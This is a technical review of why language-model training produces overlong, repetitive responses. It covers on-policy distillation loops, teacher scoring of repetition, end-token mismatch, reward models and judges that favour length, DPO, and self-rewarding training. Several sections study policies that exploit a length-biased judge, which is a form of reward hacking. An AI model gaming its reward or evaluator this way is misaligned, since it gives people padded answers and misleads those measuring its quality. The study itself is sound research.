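There is good evidence that the difference in end tokens starts the collapse in mismatched pairs. Changing only the treatment of end tokens prevented most of the growth in response length in three model families, and Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different teacher. Yang and colleagues also claim that the mismatch alone is enough to make responses fill the token budget, without any of the problems that others describe. Their experiments don't show this, because the overlong responses were also repetitive. Once the student has written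 past its answer, the teacher's scores for the repeated text may help to keep it going. Removing the mismatch prevents both the overrun and the repetition, so it can't separate their effects.

The late K2-Horizon collapse shows that a student can stop ending its outputs even when it uses the same end tokens as its teacher. Yang and colleagues accept that the other explanations remain relevant when the two models already agree on how to end. They advise ruling out a mismatch before blaming the algorithm, and this advice doesn't depend on mismatches being the usual cause.

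### How many earlier reports had mismatched pairs

This problem is most likely when a base student is paired with a post-trained teacher. Earlier reports of long or repetitive responses involved various student-teacher pairs. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, had already named mismatched special tokens, including end tokens, as one of three weaknesses of OPD.

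| Report | Student | Teacher | Could end tokens have differed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker3-7B, fine-tuned from the student | They report special-token mismatch, but both models are post-trained |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math base models, fine-tuned before OPD | OpenThinker3-7B or a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Possibly; they do not report the end tokens |
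| *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* | A post-trained Qwen3 model | A 4B model with extra reinforcement learning | Less likely, as both models are post-trained |
| Li and colleagues | A 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or the student after reinforcement learning | Less likely, as the models are closely related |

Of these four, only Luo and colleagues started from base students, which they first fine-tuned on 33,000 worked solutions. This fine-tuning could have removed the mismatch if the solutions ended with the teacher's end token, or made it worse if they ended with a different one.

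The timing of their collapse is weak evidence against a mismatch. A false penalty should discourage stopping from the first steps, but truncation in their runs stayed steady for a while and then jumped. However, a gradual fall in stopping probability can also produce a sudden jump in truncation. Their remedy does not settle the question either, because mixing complete solutions into training would help a student to stop under either explanation.

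Fu and colleagues tested the effect of problematic special tokens by masking them, which raised the student's average maths score from 36.4 to 40.7. Most of that gain came from AIME 2024, where the score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, or from three to eight problems out of 30. The same comparison gave a smaller gain, from 34.8 to 36.6, when the student trained on both maths and a simulated household task. Special-token mismatch probably hurt the student, but the masking covered more than end tokens, and these scores do not show how much of the repetition came from end tokens.

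None of the four reports establishes that different end tokens caused the growth it describes, and two of them make it fairly unlikely. Knowing which models were paired is not enough to settle the matter, since Gemma's models use different end tokens despite identical configurations, and K2-Horizon's pretrained student learned to use its teacher's token without any intervention. Researchers could check the older runs by measuring each end token's probability in both models just after a correct final answer. If the teacher gives a high probability to an end token that the student almost never uses, they could repeat the run with a single stop action and measure how much of the growth remains.

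## Repetition that the teacher model approves

Once a student starts to repeat itself, the teacher scores each new token based on the text so far, including all the earlier repetitions. These make the next repetition easier to predict, so the teacher gives high probability to text that it would almost never have begun itself. Researchers disagree about whether this rewards the student for repeating or only fails to discourage it.

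### Why repetition makes more repetition likely

A language model learns to predict documents, and some documents, such as song lyrics and log files, repeat themselves. Suppose one document in 1,000 is repetitive, with each line repeating the previous one 99% of the time, while in all other documents a line repeats the previous one 1% of the time. A reader who knows these figures should give the first repeat a probability of about 1%. The probability of another repeat rises to about 10% after one repeat, 90% after two and 99% after three. Training on this mix of documents favours similar predictions.

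This inference is sound for a document that someone else wrote. In a rollout, the student wrote the repeated text itself, perhaps by accident, but the repetition affects the next prediction in the same way. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a student kept writing "You are a helpful assistant." The student's and teacher's most likely next tokens came to be the same at every position, and the median KL divergence between their predictions fell to 0.0004 nats.

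Models also loop for other reasons. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that open reasoning models often loop at low temperatures, when sampling strongly favours the most likely tokens. Larger models looped less. Distilled students looped often even if their teachers rarely did, which the researchers attribute to errors in what the students had learned.

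Two such errors appear in an artificial task on graphs. If the step that makes progress is hard to learn and a circular step is easy, the model puts relatively more probability on the circular step. Transformers, the standard type of language model, also tend to repeat the same mistake, even when no step is hard to learn.

According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), reasoning models usually start to loop after they get stuck, and they repeat ideas before they repeat wording. A characteristic attention pattern then keeps the loop going.

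### How a teacher scores a loop

Yu and colleagues studied loops in the mismatched pair described at the start, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. On a fixed set of maths prompts, 16.8% of the student's rollouts contained loops before training and 48.4% did afterwards. Some of the loops were fluent. On a problem about the domain of log x², the trained student wrote a plausible paragraph of mathematics and repeated it 399 times. In another response, it repeated a meaningless timestamped line 1,322 times and never addressed the problem.

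To see how repetition affects the two models' predictions, Yu and colleagues extracted the repeating unit from each loop, built prefixes with different numbers of copies, and compared the models on the same following tokens. Sixteen copies cut the KL divergence between them 63-fold and made the teacher's predictions more certain.

In another experiment, the teacher took over from the student. The researchers cut looping responses 200 tokens after the loop began and let the teacher write the next 256 tokens. They compared the set $\mathcal{G}_8$ of eight-token sequences in the teacher's text with the set $\mathcal{P}_8$ from the last 256 tokens of the student's:

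$$C = \frac{|\mathcal{G}_8 \cap \mathcal{P}_8|}{|\mathcal{G}_8|}.$$

A loop counted as continuing if $C$ was at least 0.8, and the teacher continued 93% of the loops by this measure. In most of those cases $C$ was close to 1, so the teacher was copying the loop almost exactly.

The teacher always chose its most likely token in this test. If it assigned a 5% probability to leaving the loop at each repeat, it would never leave, whereas ordinary sampling would end the loop after about 20 repeats. The test shows that the teacher's top choice is to continue, but not how much probability it assigns to leaving, which affects the student's scores in distillation.

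A tiny KL divergence doesn't rule this out either. Suppose that at each token of a loop, the student has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving and the teacher has a 1 in 2,500 chance. The divergence is then about 0.00035 nats, slightly below the median in the "helpful assistant" loop, but the student's loops would last on average 40 times as long as the teacher's.

### The collapse in three pairs of models

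Luo and colleagues recorded how quickly repetitive loops can come to dominate a model's outputs. They trained three teacher-student pairs on 13,000 maths problems. In the first, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The other two pairs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, one with the same teacher and one with OpenThinker3-7B.

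Hardly any rollouts were highly repetitive early in training, but their share then rose to between 30% and 60% within about 30 steps. Over the same steps, the share of truncated rollouts rose towards 100% in all three pairs, from about half for the smaller student and 23% for the larger one. On validation problems, truncation and repetition jumped at almost the same step, and accuracy fell sharply.

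Nearly all rollouts were truncated, but at most 60% counted as highly repetitive by Luo and colleagues' strict measure. The other overlong responses may have restated the same ideas in different words or added pointless new text, such as invented subproblems.

Luo and colleagues also compared the advantages of repetitive tokens with those of other tokens. Repetitive tokens had higher advantages throughout training, but they were too rare to matter much before the collapse. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was about four to nine times that of the rest. If the factor is 6 and each token counts in proportion to its advantage, repetitive tokens carry about 6% of the total weight when they make up 1% of the text, and 72% when they make up 30%.

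This weighting exaggerates the effect of repetitive tokens on the model. Under the earlier rule for logits, an advantage $A$ changes a sampled token's logit by $A(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the logit of a nearly certain token barely changes. If the student gives repetitive tokens a probability of 99% and other tokens 80%, the repetitive tokens' share falls from 72% to about 11%. However, many copies of one loop push the parameters in the same direction, while the effects of more varied text can partly cancel out.

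### Is repetition rewarded or just left uncorrected?

Yu and colleagues stress that the student gets little correction inside a loop. Luo and colleagues go further and describe large positive signals for repetitive text. The expected advantage helps to compare these accounts. As noted earlier, it equals the negative of the reverse KL at each prefix, so it cannot be positive even inside a loop. But the tokens that continue a loop can still average above zero if the analysis counts the tokens that leave it separately. Suppose the student can either continue the loop or leave it, and leaves 1% of the time:

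| Teacher's probability of leaving | Advantage of continuing | Advantage of leaving | Expected advantage | Average change in logit of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.009 | −2.30 | −0.014 | −0.023 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.041 | +1.61 | −0.025 | +0.016 |

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average update at a prefix follows the gradient that reduces the KL divergence there. On-policy distillation therefore reinforces a loop if the teacher is less likely to leave it than the student is, and works against the loop if the teacher is more likely to leave. If the student's chance of leaving is between 0.1% and 5%, a teacher that leaves 0.1% of the time and one that leaves 5% of the time push it in opposite directions, even though both produce a negative expected advantage.

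Any correction becomes weaker as the student gets more stuck in a loop, because it scales with the student's probability of leaving. If that probability is 1 in 100,000 and the teacher's is 1 in 2,500, the average change in the logit is about +0.00004. This is about 400 times smaller than the +0.016 in the table, even though the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is higher here. Yu and colleagues' description therefore fits long loops well, whichever model is more likely to leave.

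Luo and colleagues' ratio of four to nine is harder to reconcile with an expected advantage that is never positive. If repetitive and other tokens both had positive average advantages, the batch average would be positive too. Even if the ratio compared absolute sizes and only the repetitive tokens were above zero, the batch average would be +0.5 with, for example, 30% of tokens at +4 and 70% at −1. Apart from sampling noise, the batch average cannot be positive when the student's probabilities used for scoring are the ones that generated the text. The figures could still arise if a slightly older version of the student generated the text, or if the generation and scoring software computed different probabilities.

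The jump in average advantage at the collapse does not raise that problem. Both models gave the sampled text higher probability, and the teacher's log-probability rose more than the student's. The average could have jumped by the same amount by rising from well below zero to just below zero.

Any reward inside an established loop must also be small. The teacher's probability cannot exceed 1, so a token's advantage cannot exceed $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s)$. If the student assigns the next token a probability of 99%, the advantage is at most about 0.01. But suppose after two repeats the student assigns a probability of only 20% to starting a third, and the teacher assigns 80%. Starting it then has an advantage of about +1.39. Both accounts may therefore be right about different parts of a loop, with a reward for the first few repeats and almost no signal after that.

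The teacher can reinforce a loop in this way even if it is very unlikely to make the first repeat itself. Suppose the student makes a first repeat 5% of the time and the teacher would do so 0.1% of the time. OPD gives that repeat an advantage of −3.9, which makes loops less likely to start. But once a loop has started, OPD trains the student to continue it with the same probability as the teacher. Measuring both models' probability of leaving the loop after each repeat would show which effect is stronger.

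### What the teacher favours before training

Cui and colleagues treat the teacher as an implicit reward model. Before any distillation, they ranked students' responses by average advantage per token to see which ones the teacher favoured. In a teacher-student pair where on-policy distillation later worked well, the higher-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct. In a pair that later collapsed, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, the top-ranked responses tended to be long, truncated and repetitive, and almost none were correct.

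After training, the student in the collapsing pair produced mostly the kind of response that had ranked highest. On three years of AIME problems, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the results were:

| | Teacher | Student before OPD | Student after OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Truncated | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Severely repetitive | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The teacher produced no severely repetitive responses and rarely ran out of tokens, so a developer who looked only at its answers would see no sign of the problem.

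However, the ranking does not prove that the teacher rewarded the repeated tokens, because the near-zero scores in a long loop raise a response's average, as padding does.

Cui and colleagues also found that distillation shifted probability towards the kind of response that had ranked highest. They took a fixed set of the untrained student's responses and measured how training changed the student's negative log-likelihood for them. In the collapsing pair, the change favoured the top-ranked tenth over the bottom-ranked tenth by about 26, compared with 0.07 in the successful pair.

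Yang and colleagues found that the same pair of models had mismatched end tokens, which may have contributed to both the ranking and the collapse. A truncated response has no end token, so it avoids the false penalty for stopping. In the earlier invented example, that penalty was −13.6, which would lower the average score of a 500-token response by about 0.027. Of the responses, 99.4% hit the limit but only 38% were severely repetitive, which also suggests a general failure to stop.

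But end tokens alone don't easily explain another of Cui and colleagues' results. When they excluded truncated rollouts from the loss, the run recovered from its collapse. The remaining rollouts had ended normally, so they still contained the end token that the teacher would penalise. This suggests that training on the truncated text itself helped sustain the collapse.

### Which scores lengthen the responses

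Two control experiments by Yu and colleagues help separate the effects of matched and penalised tokens. In one, the student trained only on the 60% of positions where its log-probability for the sampled token was closest to the teacher's. These positions should include most of any long loop. After training, the student's test responses averaged 12,702 tokens, slightly fewer than the 13,465 before training.

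In the other experiment, the student trained only on the 20% of positions with the greatest mismatch, where the teacher gave the sampled token much less probability than the student did. Responses grew to 29,655 tokens on average, compared with 22,395 under ordinary OPD. Accuracy nevertheless rose from 6.9% to 14.6%.

This version used only penalties, so responses in this pair can grow without any direct reward for repeated tokens. Penalties also had a large influence in ordinary OPD, where the most negative 1% of tokens contributed nearly half of the total gradient.

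The end token was probably among the heavily penalised tokens. Zhang, Liao and colleagues showed, with the same two models, that a false penalty on the student's end token caused most of its overlong responses. That penalty cannot fully explain the loops, because some began midway through a solution or with the very first tokens. But it could explain why training on penalties alone lengthened responses while training on well-matched tokens did not.

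### Less reliable guidance late in a response

Loops are an extreme case of a wider problem, since the teacher's predictions depend more and more on the student's text as a response goes on. *Less is More* (2026) defines the teacher's decay after $t$ tokens as

$$\Delta(t) = \mathrm{Acc}_T(x) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(x \mid y_{<t}),$$

which is the teacher's accuracy when it answers a prompt from the beginning minus its accuracy when it continues from the student's text. If the teacher solves 60% of the problems alone but only 25% after 5,000 tokens of the student's work, the decay is 35 percentage points. The paper concludes that late scores increasingly reflect how the teacher would continue a path that the student has already taken.

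Even when the decay is large, the teacher's scores for individual tokens may be right. A teacher may correctly give a false step low probability even if it could not rescue the answer afterwards. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether late scores help. They divided rollouts into tenths and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on one tenth at a time. Early and middle parts helped most, and training on late parts could leave the student worse than before training.

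They also measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on rollouts for 500 maths questions and found that it increased with position in the response. They interpret this as a sign that the student had moved into text unfamiliar to the teacher. Part of the increase may instead occur because only long responses reach late positions, and these tend to come from harder problems.

In Yu and colleagues' loops, by contrast, the divergence fell as the text went on. The teacher's guidance can therefore be poor both when the divergence is large, because the strong corrections may be wrong, and in a loop, where the divergence is so small that the student gets almost no correction.

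Errors in late scores matter more under full-sum credit. Zhang, Chai and colleagues calculate that if the random error in each score grows in proportion to the score's position, the mean squared error in the first token's credit grows with the cube of the response's length. The runs by Luo and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues use own-score credit, so they avoid this accumulation of error.

Li, Zuo and colleagues attribute late collapse to worsening guidance. Worse guidance would lengthen responses only if its errors consistently favoured continuing, because purely random errors would make training noisier without pushing it towards longer text. A teacher can create that consistent push by giving high probability to every further repeat, or too little probability to the student's end token.

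### A loss that shifts probability to unscored tokens

Repetition can also start with the way a loss approximates the KL divergence. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, trained models to fix problems in software projects by reading files, editing code and running tests. They compared a loss that scores only the sampled token with one that covers the set $\mathcal{K}$ of the student's $K$ most likely tokens:

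$$\ell = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{K}} \frac{p(v)}{Z}\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $Z$ is the total probability that the student gives to $\mathcal{K}$. The software treats $Z$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

With a student called GLM-4.5-Air, this loss led to severe repetition even though its value decreased overall. Training with the sampled-token loss produced no repetition. He and colleagues trace a possible cause in the gradient:

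$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{K}} \frac{p(v)}{Z}\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(v) \;+\; \nabla_\theta \log Z.$$

The sum compares the student with the teacher, but the last term does not involve the teacher. Minimising the loss pushes $Z$ down, so probability moves to tokens outside $\mathcal{K}$, which the teacher does not score. If the two models agree completely and $\mathcal{K}$ holds 95% of the probability, the sum is zero, but the update still lowers the logit of a token with a 50% probability by about 0.026 and raises the logits outside $\mathcal{K}$ by 0.05 in total, before multiplying by the learning rate. If the loss covered the whole vocabulary, $Z$ would always be 1 and the last term would vanish.

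The drift towards unlikely tokens could explain why the student's predictions first became less certain, but it explains the later repetition less directly. The drift may be connected to the repetition because it almost stops inside a loop. If $\mathcal{K}$ holds 99.999% of the probability, the same calculation gives changes of no more than about 0.00001. Loops might therefore persist while the drift disrupts more varied text.

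The same loss raised another student, Qwen3.5-9B, from 57.9% to 60.5% on a benchmark of real software problems, so it does not always cause a collapse. He et al. suggest that this student was less vulnerable because it agreed more closely with its teacher. Luo et al. and Yu et al. scored only the sampled tokens, so this drift cannot explain the loops in their experiments.

### Entropy collapse as a cause or a symptom

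Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the token that follows a prefix $s$:

$$H(s) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid s).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, so an entropy collapse could make it harder for a model to leave a loop.

*H²SD* (2026) gives an example from self-distillation, in which a model given extra information acts as its own teacher. On logic problems, training with reverse KL alone reduced entropy much more than the paper's method did, and accuracy was lower or stopped improving. The paper suggests that the model became certain too quickly and stopped exploring.

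But reverse KL does not favour certainty for its own sake. Cui and colleagues rewrite the objective in a form that, at a single prefix, gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_T(y \mid s)\big] + H(s).$$

The last term rewards higher entropy, so becoming more certain improves the objective only if the student moves enough probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Inside a loop, the teacher gives nearly all its probability to the next repeated token, so the student can become almost certain of that token without lowering the objective.

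Low entropy may be a result of looping as well as a cause. Suppose a model's entropy averages 0.5 nats per token in ordinary text and 0.01 in loops. If loops grow from 1% to 50% of the tokens, the average over all text falls from about 0.50 to 0.26, even though the model's entropy in ordinary text has not changed.

Entropy can also rise before a collapse. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that entropy rose sharply and outputs grew steadily longer shortly before a model's success at coding declined. The runs used self-distillation, and the paper suggests that the student's rising entropy also raised the teacher's, because the two share weights. He and colleagues saw the entropy of GLM-4.5-Air rise and then fall.

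A model with high average entropy can still give responses that vary little. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, reports an experiment in which self-distillation raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B solved in one attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model had higher entropy per token than a model trained with GRPO, yet its solutions were less diverse.

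To test whether falling entropy is a cause or a symptom of the loops, researchers could measure the model's entropy on a fixed set of ordinary, non-repetitive prefixes throughout training. If entropy on these prefixes fell before loops became common, the model's growing certainty could be helping to cause them. If entropy fell only in the rollouts, the simpler explanation would be that the loops lowered it.

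## Judges that prefer long answers, and models that judge themselves

A program can check a maths result, but not whether a summary is clear or advice is sound, so for many requests developers have people or another model compare whole responses. If this judge tends to prefer longer responses, the policy can raise its score by writing more. In some methods the policy is also the judge, so each update can change both its responses and how it scores them.

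### How a reward model learns to prefer length

The usual judge is a reward model, a language model that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Its training data are pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The reward model $r$ learns to make these choices likely under the formula

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

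The reward model then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the policy to score highly on it, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the result was due to length alone. They used three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences about dialogue (RLCD). Always picking the longer response matched the recorded preference 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time respectively, so the data favoured length only slightly. The reward models favoured it much more strongly. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

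Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair, and it stayed close to zero on most of them. The models' confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, as did nearly all of their confident mistakes. The models seem to have learned a lot from a few easy comparisons and little from the hard ones.

A reward model can also extrapolate a weak preference for length in its training data into a strong one. Suppose the longer response in each pair has 20 extra tokens and wins 55.7% of the time. A reward model that used only length would fit this by adding about 0.011 points per token. If the policy's responses then grew by 130 tokens, as they did on WebGPT, the reward model would predict that people prefer the new response 82% of the time, although its training data contain no pairs with such a large difference in length.

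### Separating length from everything else

Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after PPO training by length, in 20-token ranges. They measured how much the reward rose within each group and averaged these gains, weighting each group by its number of responses. The rest of the total gain comes from the policy producing longer responses.

For example, suppose 80% of responses are short and average a reward of 0, while 20% are long and average 1. After training, 20% are short and 80% are long, and both kinds average 0.05 more than before. The overall average rises from 0.20 to 0.85, but only 0.05 of that gain, about 8%, comes from higher rewards at a given length. The rest comes from the shift to long responses.

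| Preference data | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable, because training lengthened the responses so much that few groups contained responses from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange policy started near its length limit, so it had less room to gain by writing more.

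The researchers also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response came to a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|.$$

OpenAI models acting as simulated annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting ones 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. With the learned rewards, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

These annotators may favour length too, but that cannot fully explain their choices. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stopped the policy from reaching its target length through repetition, so it had to write more descriptive answers. A policy trained without the penalty won 53%.

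Balancing the training pairs, so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, gave mixed results. On Stack Exchange, it cut responses to 148 tokens, and annotators preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, reward still correlated with length at 0.62. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing.

### Reward models that overcorrect

Some newer reward models have the opposite problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school maths questions. For each question they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a wordy right answer (477 words). A judge that measures correctness should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the right answer is concise or wordy.

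The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, usually chose the right answer when it was wordy, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models did worse when the right answer was wordy and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues connect this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Benchmarks for reward models may also have contributed. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each preferred response with a rejected one of similar or greater length, which gives an advantage to a model that penalises long answers.

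The remaining preference for length looks much weaker than in 2023. On general prompts, with 64 candidate responses each, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged 0.10 across the five models. The comparison is rough because the prompts and policies differ from those in the earlier study. But if length and reward are jointly normal, the length of the highest-reward response out of 64 differs from the average by about 0.24 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.1, and by about 1.7 at 0.7.

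Fein and colleagues reduced the bias further without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, took the difference, and removed the activations' component in that direction before computing the reward. The average correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and selecting the best of 64 responses gave better results on a length-adjusted measure for four of the five models. They did not train a policy against the corrected judges, so it is unknown whether the small remaining bias would build up over many updates.

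General language models prompted to act as judges vary just as much. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how strongly five of them preferred the version of an answer with added filler, on a scale where zero means no preference. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. Whether a policy drifts toward longer or shorter answers may therefore depend on which judge its developers choose.

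### Why direct preference optimisation lengthens responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

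Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy's starting point, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from it. The implicit reward $\hat r$ works like a reward model's score but comes from the policy's own probabilities.

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small changes add up over a long response. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising every token's log-probability by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the implicit reward of a 100-token response and 1.5 to that of a 300-token response. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes DPO's optimisation sensitive to length, and reports that a correction made responses 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

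Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on two sets of human preferences. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summarisation data. The trained models nevertheless wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data.

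DPO's implicit reward had almost no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the policies' own responses. Park and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward becomes unreliable outside its training data, as a separate reward model's score can.

However, part of this correlation follows from how the implicit reward is defined. On the policy's own text, the average log-ratio at each position is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, which is never negative. The implicit reward therefore tends to rise with the length of the policy's own responses, even if training has changed only its style. The doubling in length is better evidence of a problem than the variance figure.

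To counteract the growth, Park and colleagues add a length term to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

The size of a pair's update is proportional to one minus the value of $\sigma$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and equal implicit rewards, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

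In the dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO nearly doubled response length within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. The length-regularised run improved steadily over two epochs and ended with a higher win rate and responses almost half as long.

The pairs in these experiments were fixed, so the policy's longer responses never entered the training data. DPO can therefore increase length considerably without a feedback loop.

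### Measuring win rates without the effect of length

When a judge that favours length is also used for evaluation, longer responses can be mistaken for better ones. AlpacaEval 2, a common benchmark, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

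Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\text{model} + \text{length} + \text{instruction}\big), \qquad \text{length} = \phi \tanh\left(\frac{|z_m| - |z_b|}{s}\right).$$

The first term reflects the model's general quality, and the third reflects the difficulty of the instruction. In the length term, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in their lengths, and $\phi$ measures how much length matters for this model. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if both responses were equally long. If the model and instruction terms total −0.2 and the length term is 0.5, the raw win rate is 57% and the length-controlled win rate is 45%.

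With this correction, the baseline model's concise and detailed responses scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction treats every effect of length as bias, so if a response wins because its extra paragraph is useful, the length-controlled rate may remove some of the credit.

### One set of pairs or new pairs every round

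Developers often repeat DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest policy generates new responses, a judge turns them into preference pairs, and DPO trains the policy on those pairs. Wang and colleagues classify this as an on-policy method, although the policy changes during each round while the pairs stay fixed.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two approaches with a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The first round of training used existing responses from a dataset. In the next two, the chat model wrote the responses, and the reward model Starling-RM-34B compared them. One version added a length term like Park's from the second round on.

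| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Score on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| Three rounds, no length term | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% |
| Three rounds, with length term | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% |

Responses averaged 1,376 characters at the start and about 2,060 after the first round. Without the length term, two more rounds raised the average to about 5,600, and some responses contained "meaningless repetition". With the term, the average stayed near 2,050. Training for more epochs on the fixed pairs did not significantly improve the win rate, so the new pairs did help, but they also gave the policy new opportunities to exploit the judge.

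Responses can keep getting longer from round to round for two reasons. The candidates get longer, so the response the judge prefers in the next round is likely to be longer too. The method also resets the reference model to the latest policy each round, so a limit on how far the policy may move in one round doesn't limit how far it moves in total. Response length grew from 2,060 to 5,600 characters in two rounds, or about 65% per round.

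On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, training on the fixed pairs did better than either three-round version. The large gain in raw win rate on AlpacaEval may therefore exaggerate how much the extra rounds improved the model, even after accounting for length.

### Self-rewarding training

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate judge with the model itself. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written responses and on examples of scoring responses out of five. In each round, the model wrote four responses to every prompt and scored each one three times. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair for DPO. The updated model then wrote and judged the next set of responses.

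In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the average length of responses on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 before self-rewarding training to 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. They give no unit, but AlpacaEval lengths are normally measured in characters. The raw win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. They did not publish a length-controlled win rate, but they note that length may have contributed to the gains and leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their method.

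Some of the improvement was probably real. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model wrote which. They increasingly preferred the later models to a baseline trained only on human-written responses. The model's agreement with human rankings of response pairs also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But people can prefer longer answers too, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same two rounds.

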